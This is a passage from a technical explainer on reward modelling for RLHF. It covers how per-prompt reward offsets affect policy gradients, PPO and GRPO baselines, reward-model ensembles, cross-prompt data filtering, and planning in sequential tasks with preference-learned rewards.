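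Σₐ π(a|s)(r(s,a) + c(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s,a) + c(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. The KL penalty doesn't contain the reward. Every policy's objective therefore changes by the same amount, the average of c(s) over prompts, and the policy that was best is still best. This also holds if the developer can choose only among the policies that a particular network can represent.

Rafailov and colleagues prove the result as their Lemma 2, using the formula for the unrestricted optimum, π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β)/Z(s). The shift multiplies both exp(r(s,a)/β) and Z(s) by exp(c(s)/β), which cancels. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, prompt A gives:

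| Rewards | Best policy | Objective at the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.31 |
| −3, −4, −5 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | −3.69 |
| 102, 101, 100 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 101.31 |

Two developers could train identical policies and report objectives a hundred points apart.

### Noise in the gradient

Z(s) is a sum over every possible response, so developers can't compute the optimum directly. They improve the policy in small steps, using the policy gradient. For one prompt, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's weights is

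E[r(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)],

where the expectation is over responses from π. Developers estimate it by sampling responses and scoring them. A shift adds

c(s) Σₐ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = c(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = c(s) ∇1 = 0,

so the expected gradient doesn't change, but the estimate from any one sample does. Suppose the policy has one adjustable logit (a score that a softmax turns into a probability) for each response to prompt A, and starts out uniform. The variance of a one-sample estimate, added up over the three logits, is then 2/9 + (2/3)r̄², where r̄ is the average reward:

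| Rewards | Expected gradient | Variance of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.33, 0, −0.33 | 0.22 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.33, 0, −0.33 | 0.89 |
| −3, −4, −5 | 0.33, 0, −0.33 | 10.89 |
| 102, 101, 100 | 0.33, 0, −0.33 | 6,801 |

With the rewards (−3, −4, −5), each step lowers the probability of the sampled response, even if it is the best one. The policy improves only on average, because sampling a worse response lowers its probability more. Matching the precision of the first row takes 49 times as many samples.

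The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s) from the reward. Like c(s), it cancels from the expected gradient. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, explain the standard choice with the identity

E[(r − b)²] = Var(r) + (b − μ)²,

where μ is the expected reward under the current policy. The left side is smallest at b = μ. (The exact minimiser of the gradient's variance also depends on the size of ∇ log π, which is expensive to compute, so developers usually ignore it.)

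Zero-sum rewards do best in the table because the policy there is uniform. Once the policy reaches (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the expected value of the rewards (2, 1, 0) has risen from 1 to 1.58. The ideal baseline changes with the policy, so no fixed normalisation of the reward model can replace it.

Developers often subtract the KL penalty from each reward before computing the gradient. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that, at the optimum, this penalised reward, r − β log(π/π_ref), is the same for every response. For prompt A it is β log Z, or 1.31. Subtracting 1.31 as a baseline leaves zero for every sample, so the noise vanishes too. Rafailov and colleagues note that leaving out β log Z(s) doesn't change the optimal policy but can make the gradient noisy and training unstable.

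### When the baseline has to be learned

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the default algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward V(s). It then updates the policy using the advantage, which in the simplest case is r(s,a) − V(s). If all the rewards for a prompt rise by 5, the correct V(s) also rises by 5, and the advantages computed from it stay the same. But the critic has to learn this shift, separately for each prompt if c(s) follows no pattern, and until it does, the advantages are too high by up to 5.

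Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call an algorithm invariant if any two equivalent reward functions produce identical policy updates on the same prompts and responses. They prove that PPO isn't invariant when the critic starts from the same values for both reward functions.

Clipping is one of two features of PPO that can make the error do more than add noise. PPO stops raising a response's probability once it has grown by a set fraction, such as 20%, if the advantage is positive, and stops lowering it once it has fallen by that fraction if the advantage is negative. A shift can make a negative advantage positive and so change which updates PPO blocks. The constant then no longer cancels from the average update.

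PPO also usually treats each token as a separate action, while the reward arrives only at the end of the response. An uncorrected shift is therefore discounted at earlier tokens. If the discount is 0.95 per token, a shift of 5 adds 5 to the advantage of the last token but only 0.38 to that of a token fifty places earlier. Until the critic has learned the shift, a positive constant favours ending the response soon, and a negative one favours continuing.

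Wu, Zhu and colleagues propose P3O, which samples two responses to each prompt and, before corrections for reused samples and clipping, follows the average of

½ (r(s,a) − r(s,b)) ∇ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

In P3O, the constant cancels from every update, and no critic is needed. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time. That result doesn't show how much reward shifts matter, because P3O also differs from PPO by applying updates to whole responses instead of individual tokens.

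Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They subtracted a reference reward for each prompt before running PPO on a helpfulness task, and performance didn't change. They trained for 20,000 steps, which they found sufficient for convergence, so the critic had time to adjust. PPO isn't invariant to these shifts, but in this experiment that had no visible effect on the final policy.

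### Subtracting a group mean

Many newer methods have no critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in 2024, samples a group of G responses to the same prompt. In the notation of *Range-GRPO* (2026), response i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ_r,

where r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Adding c(s) raises rᵢ and r̄ equally, so it cancels exactly from the first step, however large it is. A developer who uses GRPO with a single reward model has no need to centre that model first.

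*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) notes that a baseline keeps the gradient unbiased only if it doesn't depend on the sampled response. The group mean does depend on it, since it includes that response's own reward. Before the division by σ_r, this only shrinks the expected gradient, because rᵢ − r̄ is (G − 1)/G times the difference between rᵢ and the average of the other rewards. With four responses, the expected gradient is 25% too small but points in the right direction. Using the average of the other rewards as the baseline removes this shrinkage.

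A mean of a few rewards is noisy, so Zeng and colleagues mix it with the average over the whole batch of prompts. The best weight on the batch average is roughly v/(v + s), where v is the variance of a prompt's estimated mean and s is the variance of the true means across prompts. In their experiments on mathematics problems, the mixture did better than the leave-one-out mean alone. The rewards there depended on whether the answer was correct, so differences between prompts reflected real differences in difficulty.

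When the reward model is fitted to comparisons, s also includes variation in the arbitrary constants. Suppose half the prompts have rewards (2, 1, 0) and half have (−3, −4, −5), with a uniform policy and four responses per prompt. Then v is 0.22 and s is 6.25, so the batch average gets about 3% of the weight and mixing barely helps. If the reward model instead gives (1, 0, −1) on every prompt, s is zero and the batch average gets nearly all the weight. Centring the reward model first therefore makes the method more useful, although it doesn't change the optimal policy.

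### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by σ_r also removes the scale of the reward gaps. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 0) both give advantages of about (1.22, 0, −1.22), even though annotators prefer the best response to the worst 88% of the time in the first case and only 55% of the time in the second. Gaps are identified under the Bradley–Terry model, so the division discards information that the comparisons supplied. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula gives 0/0. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that implementations either add a small constant to σ_r or skip the group.

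The effect is easiest to work out when rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SPPO* (2026) shows that if a proportion p of the answers are correct, the advantages are

√((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one.

When the success rate p on a prompt is 0.5, GRPO gives correct answers an advantage of 1 and incorrect answers −1. When p is 0.1, the advantages are 3 and −0.33. With large groups and no clipping, the average step is then ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. So GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 on one prompt adds more correct answers than raising it from 0.9 to 0.98 on another, but it increases 2 arcsin √p by only 0.20, compared with 0.36.

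Zeng and colleagues omit the division, citing 2025 work that found it biases the objective without improving results. Range-GRPO also builds on Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing.

### Training on older responses

The constant cancels from the expected gradient only if the responses come from the current policy. To save computation, developers often reuse responses from an earlier policy, π_old. The average of ∇ log π under π_old isn't zero, and for the policy with one logit per response, it is π_old − π.

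Suppose prompt A's policy has reached its optimum, the old responses came from a uniform policy, and the baseline is the ideal 1.31. If the rewards rise by 5 and the baseline stays the same, every response has an advantage of 5. The average update is 5(π_old − π), or (−1.66, 0.44, 1.22), which moves the policy away from the best response.

Cao and colleagues prove that a broad class of such updates can leave the optimum unchanged in only two ways. Either the developer weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to that under the old one, which is very noisy for long texts, or the updates include the KL penalty and a baseline that equals β log Z(s) at the optimum. The group mean of the penalised rewards is such a baseline. Adding c(s) to every reward also adds c(s) to this mean, so c(s) cancels again.

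They also find that deliberately shifting the baseline below the mean is useful, because it pulls the policy towards π_old and so makes it more conservative on responses that the data cover poorly.

### Combining several reward models

Developers may train several reward models on the same data to average out their errors, or separate ones for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model has its own constant for each prompt. As with different types of annotator, these constants don't affect which response has the highest mean or weighted sum, but they can affect which has the highest minimum. Suppose one model scores three responses (2, 1, 0) and another scores them (0, 1.5, 3):

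| Shift to second model | Minimum | Chosen by minimum | Mean | Chosen by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Second | 1, 1.25, 1.5 | Third |
| +10 | 2, 1, 0 | First | 6, 6.25, 6.5 | Third |
| −10 | −10, −8.5, −7 | Third | −4, −3.75, −3.5 | Third |

After a large enough shift, one model supplies the minimum for every response to a given prompt, and the other has no effect. The model that supplies the minimum can vary from prompt to prompt. The shift changes training as well as selection. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the best policy under the minimum is (0.212, 0.576, 0.212) without a shift and (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) with a shift of +10.

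The median of two scores is their mean, so the problem appears only with a third model. If that model scores the responses (0, 1, 0.5), the second response has the highest median, but adding 10 to the second model's scores gives the first response the highest median. Another way to penalise disagreement is to subtract the standard deviation across models from their mean. This also depends on the constants, and for two models it equals the minimum if the standard deviation is calculated with the number of models as the divisor.

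This is why Eisenstein and colleagues added their penalty on the sum of each pair's rewards. They wanted a combined score that would fall when reward models disagreed, since a language model in training can exploit one reward model's mistakes. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, with five fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining seeds. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining seeds chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. Combining five models was more robust than using one, especially when their pretraining seeds differed, but it didn't correct mistakes that all five shared. Taking the minimum of the models' rewards did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

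Centring makes the minimum well defined, but the response it selects still depends on the centring convention. For the two models in the table, the zero-sum scores are (1, 0, −1) and (−1.5, 0, 1.5), so the minimum selects the second response. If both models are anchored to the first response, it selects the first, and if both are anchored to the third, it selects the third. The models rank the responses in opposite orders, so any alternative to the anchor scores below zero on one of them. The minimum of anchored scores measures how far a response beats the anchor according to the least favourable model, which can be useful, but only if the anchor is a sensible standard.

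### Transforming the reward

Any non-linear function of a single reward raises the same problem, as Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose a developer trains on log σ(r) instead of r, so that very high rewards bring little extra benefit. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the best policy's probabilities are proportional to σ(r):

| Rewards | Best policy for log σ(r) | Best policy for log σ(r − middle response's reward) |
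|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.417, 0.346, 0.237 | 0.487, 0.333, 0.179 |
| −3, −4, −5 | 0.658, 0.249, 0.093 | 0.487, 0.333, 0.179 |
| 102, 101, 100 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.487, 0.333, 0.179 |

The last column uses the transformation that Wang and colleagues recommend,

u(s,a) = log σ(r(s,a) − r_ref(s)),

where r_ref(s) is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. The shift cancels inside the brackets. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r(s,a) − r_ref(s)) is the probability that annotators prefer a to the reference. If "good" means "preferred to the reference", u is the log-probability that the response is good, and training on it with β = 1 multiplies each response's original probability by its chance of being good, then rescales.

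The transformation is nearly linear well below the reference and flattens out above it. For two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on raw rewards with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10, while training on u multiplies them by only 1.01. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 responses that the starting model gave to each prompt. This percentile shifts with c(s) just as the rewards do, so the difference between a response's reward and the reference is still identified.

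Adding the transformed rewards from several models is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgments are independent given the prompt and response, the sum is the log-probability that the response is good in every respect. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards, measured from the references, have equal sums. But the probabilities multiply to 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so the balanced response has the higher transformed sum.

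Wang and colleagues trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the sum of transformed rewards worked substantially better than a weighted sum of raw rewards. When they trained for helpfulness alone, applying log σ without first subtracting the reference value, which puts the threshold at an arbitrary zero, worked worse than using the raw reward.

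## Can scores for different prompts be compared?

Best-of-n selection and most training methods compare responses to one prompt at a time, so the prompt's constant c(s), or offset, cancels. Other uses combine scores from different prompts and therefore depend on the offsets. For example, a developer may keep the highest-scoring 30% of a dataset, accept only responses above a fixed score, or track a model's average reward from month to month.

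### What an offset can change

Suppose prompt A's rewards stay at (2, 1, 0), and B's rewards come from any of the same three candidate functions as before, which fit the comparisons equally well. A developer might keep the two highest-scoring of the six responses, or accept every response that scores above 0.5. The developer might also calculate the average reward of a policy that gives each response to a prompt equal probability, as A's share of the prompts rises from 50% to 80%.

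| Rewards for B | Two responses kept | Their true average reward | Accepted above 0.5 | Average reward of the same policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −4, −5 (true) | A's best and middle | 1.5 | Two of A's | Rises from −1.5 to 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Best of each | −0.5 | Two of A's, two of B's | Stays at 1 |
| 7, 6, 5 | B's best and middle | −3.5 | Two of A's, all of B's | Falls from 3.5 to 2 |

All three reward functions rank the responses to each prompt perfectly, so a benchmark of within-prompt accuracy can't tell them apart.

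Average reward is safer for comparing policies on the same prompts, because the offsets add the same amount to every policy's average. The offsets can still change the share of responses above a threshold.

Audits of reward models can have the same problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measure how much a reward relies on a feature such as length by regressing scores on the feature, pooled over prompts. They point out that offsets change this measure but not the best policy under the KL penalty. Suppose all of A's responses have 100 words and all of B's have 300. With length as the only feature, the measure is −1.1 per hundred words in the table's first row and +1.9 in its last, although every comparison was between responses of equal length. A developer who subtracted this effect to correct the reward would change the reward gaps on any prompt whose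 responses vary in length, and so change the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues give a centred version of the measure that avoids this.

### Selecting data with Poolwise

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) propose a test of how much offsets matter in real reward models. They pool N responses to many prompts, where each response has a quality label that the reward model doesn't see. They keep the fraction q with the highest scores (30% in their main analysis) and report the average label of the kept responses. They report within-prompt accuracy separately.

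They divide the shortfall from a perfect selection into two parts. The allocation headroom is how much the model's selection would improve if someone who knew the labels chose how many of its top-ranked responses to keep for each prompt. It measures the loss from drawing on the wrong prompts. The ordering headroom is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from ranking responses to the same prompt wrongly. Offsets affect only the allocation headroom. In the last row of the table above, the allocation headroom is 1.5 − (−3.5) = 5 and the ordering headroom is zero.

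The main pool comes from HelpSteer, where annotators rated the helpfulness of individual responses from 0 to 4. The pool has 378 prompts with four responses each, so the 30% selection keeps 454 responses. A random selection has an average rating of 2.83, and a perfect selection has an average of 3.73. Selecting by the raw scores of the six core reward models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters each, gives averages of 3.20 to 3.33.

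Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then centred the scores. For each prompt, they subtracted the average score of twelve reference responses, which they sampled from two small language models. This leaves every within-prompt ranking unchanged, but it lowered the average rating for all six models:

| Reward model | Training labels | Kept responses replaced | Allocation headroom, raw | Allocation headroom, centred | Ordering headroom | Change in average rating |
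|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 50% | 0.425 | 0.758 | 0.035 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 50% | 0.449 | 0.714 | 0.044 | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Comparisons | 38% | 0.476 | 0.623 | 0.055 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | 0.363 | 0.491 | 0.040 | −0.128 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | 0.416 | 0.566 | 0.037 | −0.150 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 0.386 | 0.452 | 0.035 | −0.066 |

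For the first model, centring replaced half of the kept responses. The ones it removed had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, so the average for the whole selection fell by 0.33. In general, centring selected fewer responses from prompts with good responses and more from prompts with poor ones. The loss appeared at every retention rate from 10 to 70%.

Allocation accounts for most of the shortfall even before centring. Part of allocation's share is probably noise, because only one annotator rated each response and the ideal allocation benefits from ratings that are high by chance.

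Losses also appeared with other models and on other datasets. Two Claude models acting as judges lost 0.098 and 0.215. A model from *WildReward* (2026), trained to predict ordered levels of user satisfaction, lost 0.165. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, centring lowered the pass rate of the kept responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six core models. On news summaries, it lowered the share of key facts covered for five of the six, though the evidence was weak for one of these, and made almost no difference for the sixth, ArmoRM.

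### Training with and without a target for the average

A second experiment changed the training loss. If responses to a prompt have rewards rⱼ, ratings hⱼ and errors eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ, the squared error of an ordinary regression splits into two terms:

(1/n) Σⱼ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σⱼ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

A shift cancels from the first term, so only the second fixes the level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one set of models with both terms, one with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and one without the second term. They used 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and five random seeds, then selected 30% of the responses to 1,123 other prompts:

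| Model size | Target for the average | Within-prompt pair accuracy | Average rating of kept responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| 1.7B | Shuffled | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| 1.7B | None | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6B | Correct | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| 0.6B | Shuffled | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| 0.6B | None | 0.742 | 3.202 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct target raised the average rating by 0.118 compared with no target (interval 0.072 to 0.160), and the difference was positive for every seed. A random selection would average 2.85. The models without a target ranked responses to the same prompt better but selected across prompts worse, so a developer who used pair accuracy to choose between the two kinds of model would choose the worse filter.

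The opposite mistake is possible too. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts, and choosing the top-scoring response captured just 21% of the possible gain over a random choice. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so agreement about prompts accounted for much of the overall correlation. (Frequent ties also hurt the judge's choices.)

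### Why an unidentified offset can be informative

Three of the six core models learned from comparisons, which contain no information about offsets, yet removing their offsets made selection worse. If a model's offsets were random, removing them should normally have helped.

There is no contradiction. The likelihood leaves the offsets free, but training still gives them particular values, which must come from somewhere else.

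Shared weights may determine how scores compare across prompts. The crude length model with w = 1 gives one point per hundred words, so a prompt with responses of 100 and 200 words has an average reward of 1.5, and one with responses of 300 and 400 words has an average of 3.5. No comparison linked the two prompts. The difference comes from using the same w for both, which assumes that length is worth as much between prompts as within them. A large network may similarly apply what it learned about relevance or correctness across prompts, and give low scores to every response to a prompt when all of them are wrong. That assumption would be useful, but within-prompt comparisons can't test it.

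Pretraining and regularisation can also affect how scores differ between prompts. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't change a linear model's weight on a feature of the prompt alone, just as they can't change the constant in a network's last layer, but a regularisation penalty can shrink that weight. A pretrained network's starting weights already encode a good deal about language, possibly including which questions are hard to answer well.

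Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that offsets do follow a pattern. They sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and averaged the scores from reward models trained on comparisons. For one of these reward models, a linear function of a numerical representation of the prompt explained 46 to 59% of the variance in the averages on held-out prompts. They suggest that training on many prompts, with few responses to each, may push a network towards a single scale. Another possibility is that some responses, such as refusals, get low scores on every prompt. They describe both ideas as speculation. (Their application, choosing which language model should answer a prompt, compares expected rewards on one prompt, so the offset cancels.)

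An offset can be predictable without being informative about quality, as it would be if it equalled the number of words in the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide more direct evidence by selecting responses with predictors fitted only on prompt-level information, which couldn't distinguish between responses to the same prompt. The selected responses averaged 3.02 to 3.15, well above the 2.83 for random selection. For the two Skywork models, these predictors also beat selection by the centred score.

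They also centred models from a companion experiment that were trained on pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, a later dataset. The version with no target for the average lost 0.159, slightly more than the 0.141 lost by the version with the correct target. Its offsets therefore carried useful information even though its loss did not constrain them. Tulu-3 is the clearest case among the released models because it was trained on comparisons and has no documented exposure to either HelpSteer dataset. Some of the others may have learned prompt levels from the data used to test them.

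Across prompts, the core models' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. This suggests that the useful part of the offset depends on scoring the responses together with their own prompt, and that length or style alone can't explain it.

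These results don't show whether the effect comes from shared weights, pretraining or regularisation. All the models trained in these experiments started from pretrained weights, and the matched comparisons changed only the target for the average. Training the same network from random weights, or with different penalties, would help to distinguish the explanations.

### The case for removing offsets

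*Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view and treats the offset as a bias. Suppose one training prompt asks for an academic paper, another asks for a short brief, and every response has the requested format. If the first prompt has a much higher offset, the network may learn to associate the extra reward with the academic format instead of the prompt. During later training, it could then score an academic paper above a brief even when the user asked for a brief. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, but an ordinary reward model scores a technical article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15).

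Their remedy adds an output C(s), computed from the prompt alone, and a penalty on the distance between C(s) and the two rewards in each pair. They then subtract C(s) from the reward before training the policy. With this method the advertisement comes first, at −4.19 against −5.76. The subtraction can't be what reversed the order, because it lowers both scores equally. The change must come from training with the penalty, which we can rewrite as

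(r⁺ − C)² + (r⁻ − C)² = 2(r̄ − C)² + ½(r⁺ − r⁻)²,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses and r̄ is their average. The first term on the right pulls the pair's average towards a value that the network can predict from the prompt, and the second shrinks the gap.

Both accounts could be right about different parts of the offset. Wang, Shi and colleagues study policy training, where the offset has no legitimate role and leakage into the response's format would change the reward gaps. But they assume that average rewards should be similar across prompts once the bias is removed, which isn't true of every dataset.

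### When prompts differ little in quality

In HelpSteer, about 26% of the variance in ratings lies between prompts, so some prompts do have better responses than others. In HelpSteer2, that share is close to zero, but 34 to 64% of the variance in the six core models' scores lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the correlation between scores and ratings over all responses, before and after centring each score on the prompt's other rated responses. Centring lowered the correlation for all six models on HelpSteer and raised it slightly for four of them on HelpSteer2, although the top 30% of HelpSteer2 responses by centred score had no higher average rating than the top 30% by raw score. The two datasets also differ in their raters, response sources and rating procedures, so the share of rating variance between prompts may not be the only cause of the different results.

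Some of the variation in scores between prompts looks like an artefact. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, responses to the longer half of the prompts scored lower on average with all 17 models tested, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, but human ratings showed no clear difference. If this gap is an artefact, filtering by raw score would discard too many answers to long prompts.

Fixed thresholds also transferred poorly to another dataset. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35% on the other half, but 46 to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models. Some of that increase may reflect better responses. The reward models also ranked five language models by average reward, with different mixes of prompts for the language models in each of twenty random assignments. The ranking differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts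 in 0 to 12 of the assignments, depending on the reward model. Centring didn't clearly bring the rankings closer to those of a separate judge.

Better selection should matter most when developers train on the selected data, but there is little evidence on this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned two versions of a small language model, one on data filtered by raw scores and the other on data filtered by centred scores, and judges preferred neither. Both versions won only 50 to 51% of comparisons with the original model, so training had little measurable effect with either filter.

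## What changes when decisions follow one another?

Like filtering a dataset, planning depends on the free constants whenever an action determines which state comes next.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent picks one of two doors and then makes one more choice in the room behind it. Room X offers rewards of 10 and 9, room Y offers 1 and 0, and choosing a door gives no reward. The door to room X is better by 9 points.

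Annotators compare the two options in each room, and they judge the doors by immediate reward alone. They prefer the better option 73.1% of the time in both rooms and split evenly over the doors. Zero-sum normalisation then gives (0.5, −0.5) in each room and (0, 0) for the doors. The best total is 0.5 behind either door, so an agent using the learned reward no longer has a reason to prefer the first. If the second door had a true reward of 0.2, the agent would choose it and earn 8.8 fewer points than behind the first door. Setting the worse option to zero fails too, because both rooms get (1, 0).

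In general, adding c(s) to every reward in state s changes a policy's expected total by

E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ)],

where sₜ is the state at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With one decision, the sum contains only the first state, which the policy can't influence. With several, it contains states that the policy chose to visit.

### A constant for every step

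Even one constant shared by all states can reverse a task. Suppose each step costs 1 point until the agent reaches an exit, so the best policy leaves as fast as possible. Now add 2 to the reward of every step. An agent that leaves after 3 steps gets 3 instead of −3, one that leaves after 10 gets 10 instead of −10, and one that never leaves does best of all. (If every episode lasted equally long, the shift would add the same amount to every total and do no harm.)

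Preferences may not reveal the mistake. In robotics and games, annotators usually compare segments, which are short clips of behaviour, and the standard model applies the logistic function to the difference between the segments' summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that, under this model, preferences between segments of equal length can't reveal the shift. If each segment has n steps, adding c to the reward at every step adds cn to both sums, so their difference stays the same. Because the segments can start in different states, the comparisons do constrain how rewards in different states relate to one another, but they don't determine c.

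Their solution is to treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where the reward for every step is fixed at zero, and to include segments that reach it early. For example, a three-step segment that exits on its first step has a true reward sum of −1, and one that stays inside throughout has a sum of −3, so the model predicts that annotators prefer the early exit 88.1% of the time. Under the shifted reward, the sums are 1 and 3 and the prediction falls to 11.9%, so the two rewards can now be distinguished from the labels.

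Knox and colleagues tested this with people. In a grid world, a delivery van gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses 1 or 2 on most other moves. After filtering out subjects who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. With all of the data, the summed-reward model led to a near-optimal policy. Without the segments that ended early, its policy scored −12.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1.

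The repair is correct only if time after the exit is worth zero to the annotators. If finishing a delivery frees the driver for other paid work, that time may be worth 1 point per step to them. Setting it to zero would then turn a true reward of −1 per step before the exit into an apparent reward of −2. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also point out that earlier papers fixed the free constant by normalising rewards, bounding the network's output or penalising large weights, without discussing the assumptions about the task behind those choices. In the exit task, where every action has a reward of −1, zero-sum normalisation would set every reward to zero and leave the agent indifferent between leaving and staying forever.

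### Preferences based on regret

Summed reward is also an implausible account of how people compare segments. Suppose one two-step segment in the exit task moves towards the exit and another moves away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each equally often, but most people would surely prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far a segment departs from the best possible behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected total from state s, and Q\*(s,a) the expected total from taking action a and then acting optimally. The difference

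A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)

is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. A segment's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, and the preference probability is σ(regret of the other segment − regret of this one). Moving towards the exit has no regret. Each step away costs 2 points, one for the step and one for the step back, so the second segment has a regret of 4 and the model predicts a 98.2% preference for the first.

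With a reward of +1 per step, neither segment would have any regret, because both stay inside, and the prediction would be 50%. So regret-based preferences can reveal the shift even between segments of equal length. Given unlimited data covering every pair of segments of a given length, these preferences determine which policies are optimal, as Knox and colleagues prove, but they don't determine the reward itself.

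On the human data, the regret model had an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. Without the early-ending segments, the regret model's policy scored 0.999, compared with −12.7 for summed reward. The advantage is much smaller when the data contain such segments. In 100 simulated delivery tasks, where each model learned from 3,000 preferences it had generated itself, regret led to near-optimal policies in 96 and summed reward in 91.

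The regret model needs annotators who can recognise good play, and fitting it requires re-estimating the best achievable totals each time the reward changes. It may also perform worse when it does not match how the labels were produced. In simulations, fitting summed reward to regret-based labels worked better than fitting regret to labels based on summed reward.

### When the learned reward is an advantage

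*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, a follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, shows that if people judge by regret, developers who fit summed reward have been learning an approximation of A\* rather than a reward. Both models are a logistic function of a difference between sums, so the fitting procedure is the same whichever quantity is summed.

Annotators who look ahead would prefer the first door by 9 points. The advantages are (0, −9) for the doors and (0, −1) in each room. An agent that treats these as rewards can total 0 through the first door and at most −9 through the second, so it still chooses correctly. Knox and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the highest reward in every state is zero. No policy can then total more than zero, and taking a zero-reward action in every state reaches that total, so the best action at each step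 is the one with the highest immediate reward.

That proof requires the best action in each state to have a reward of zero, rather than the average reward to be zero. If room Y's rewards were instead 1 and −29, the advantages there would be (0, −30) and the others would stay the same. Zero-sum normalisation would turn them into (15, −15) in Y, (0.5, −0.5) in X and (4.5, −4.5) for the doors. The best total would then be 5 through the first door and 10.5 through the second, so the agent would pick the wrong door, because an action in Y that it would never choose raises the normalised reward of the best action there.

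Setting the best action to zero isn't safe either. If annotators judge only immediate reward, it gives (0, −1) in both of the original rooms and (0, 0) for the doors, which again loses the first door's advantage. The right normalisation depends on what the annotators were judging, so Knox and colleagues advise against imposing this one.

If the fitted function is an advantage, the choice is unnecessary, because the agent can take the action with the highest value in each state without adding up future values. Adding the same constant to every action's value in a state doesn't change which action is highest. An agent that plans with the fitted function as a reward is more sensitive to such constants, because estimation leaves the best action's value slightly above or below zero. If some loop of states has a positive total, the agent circles forever, and if every loop has a negative total,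 it heads for an exit, whatever the true task requires. Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 simulated runs. Performance differed in 75, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of them. Including transitions from a zero-reward absorbing state moved the best action's value closer to zero, though not all the way.

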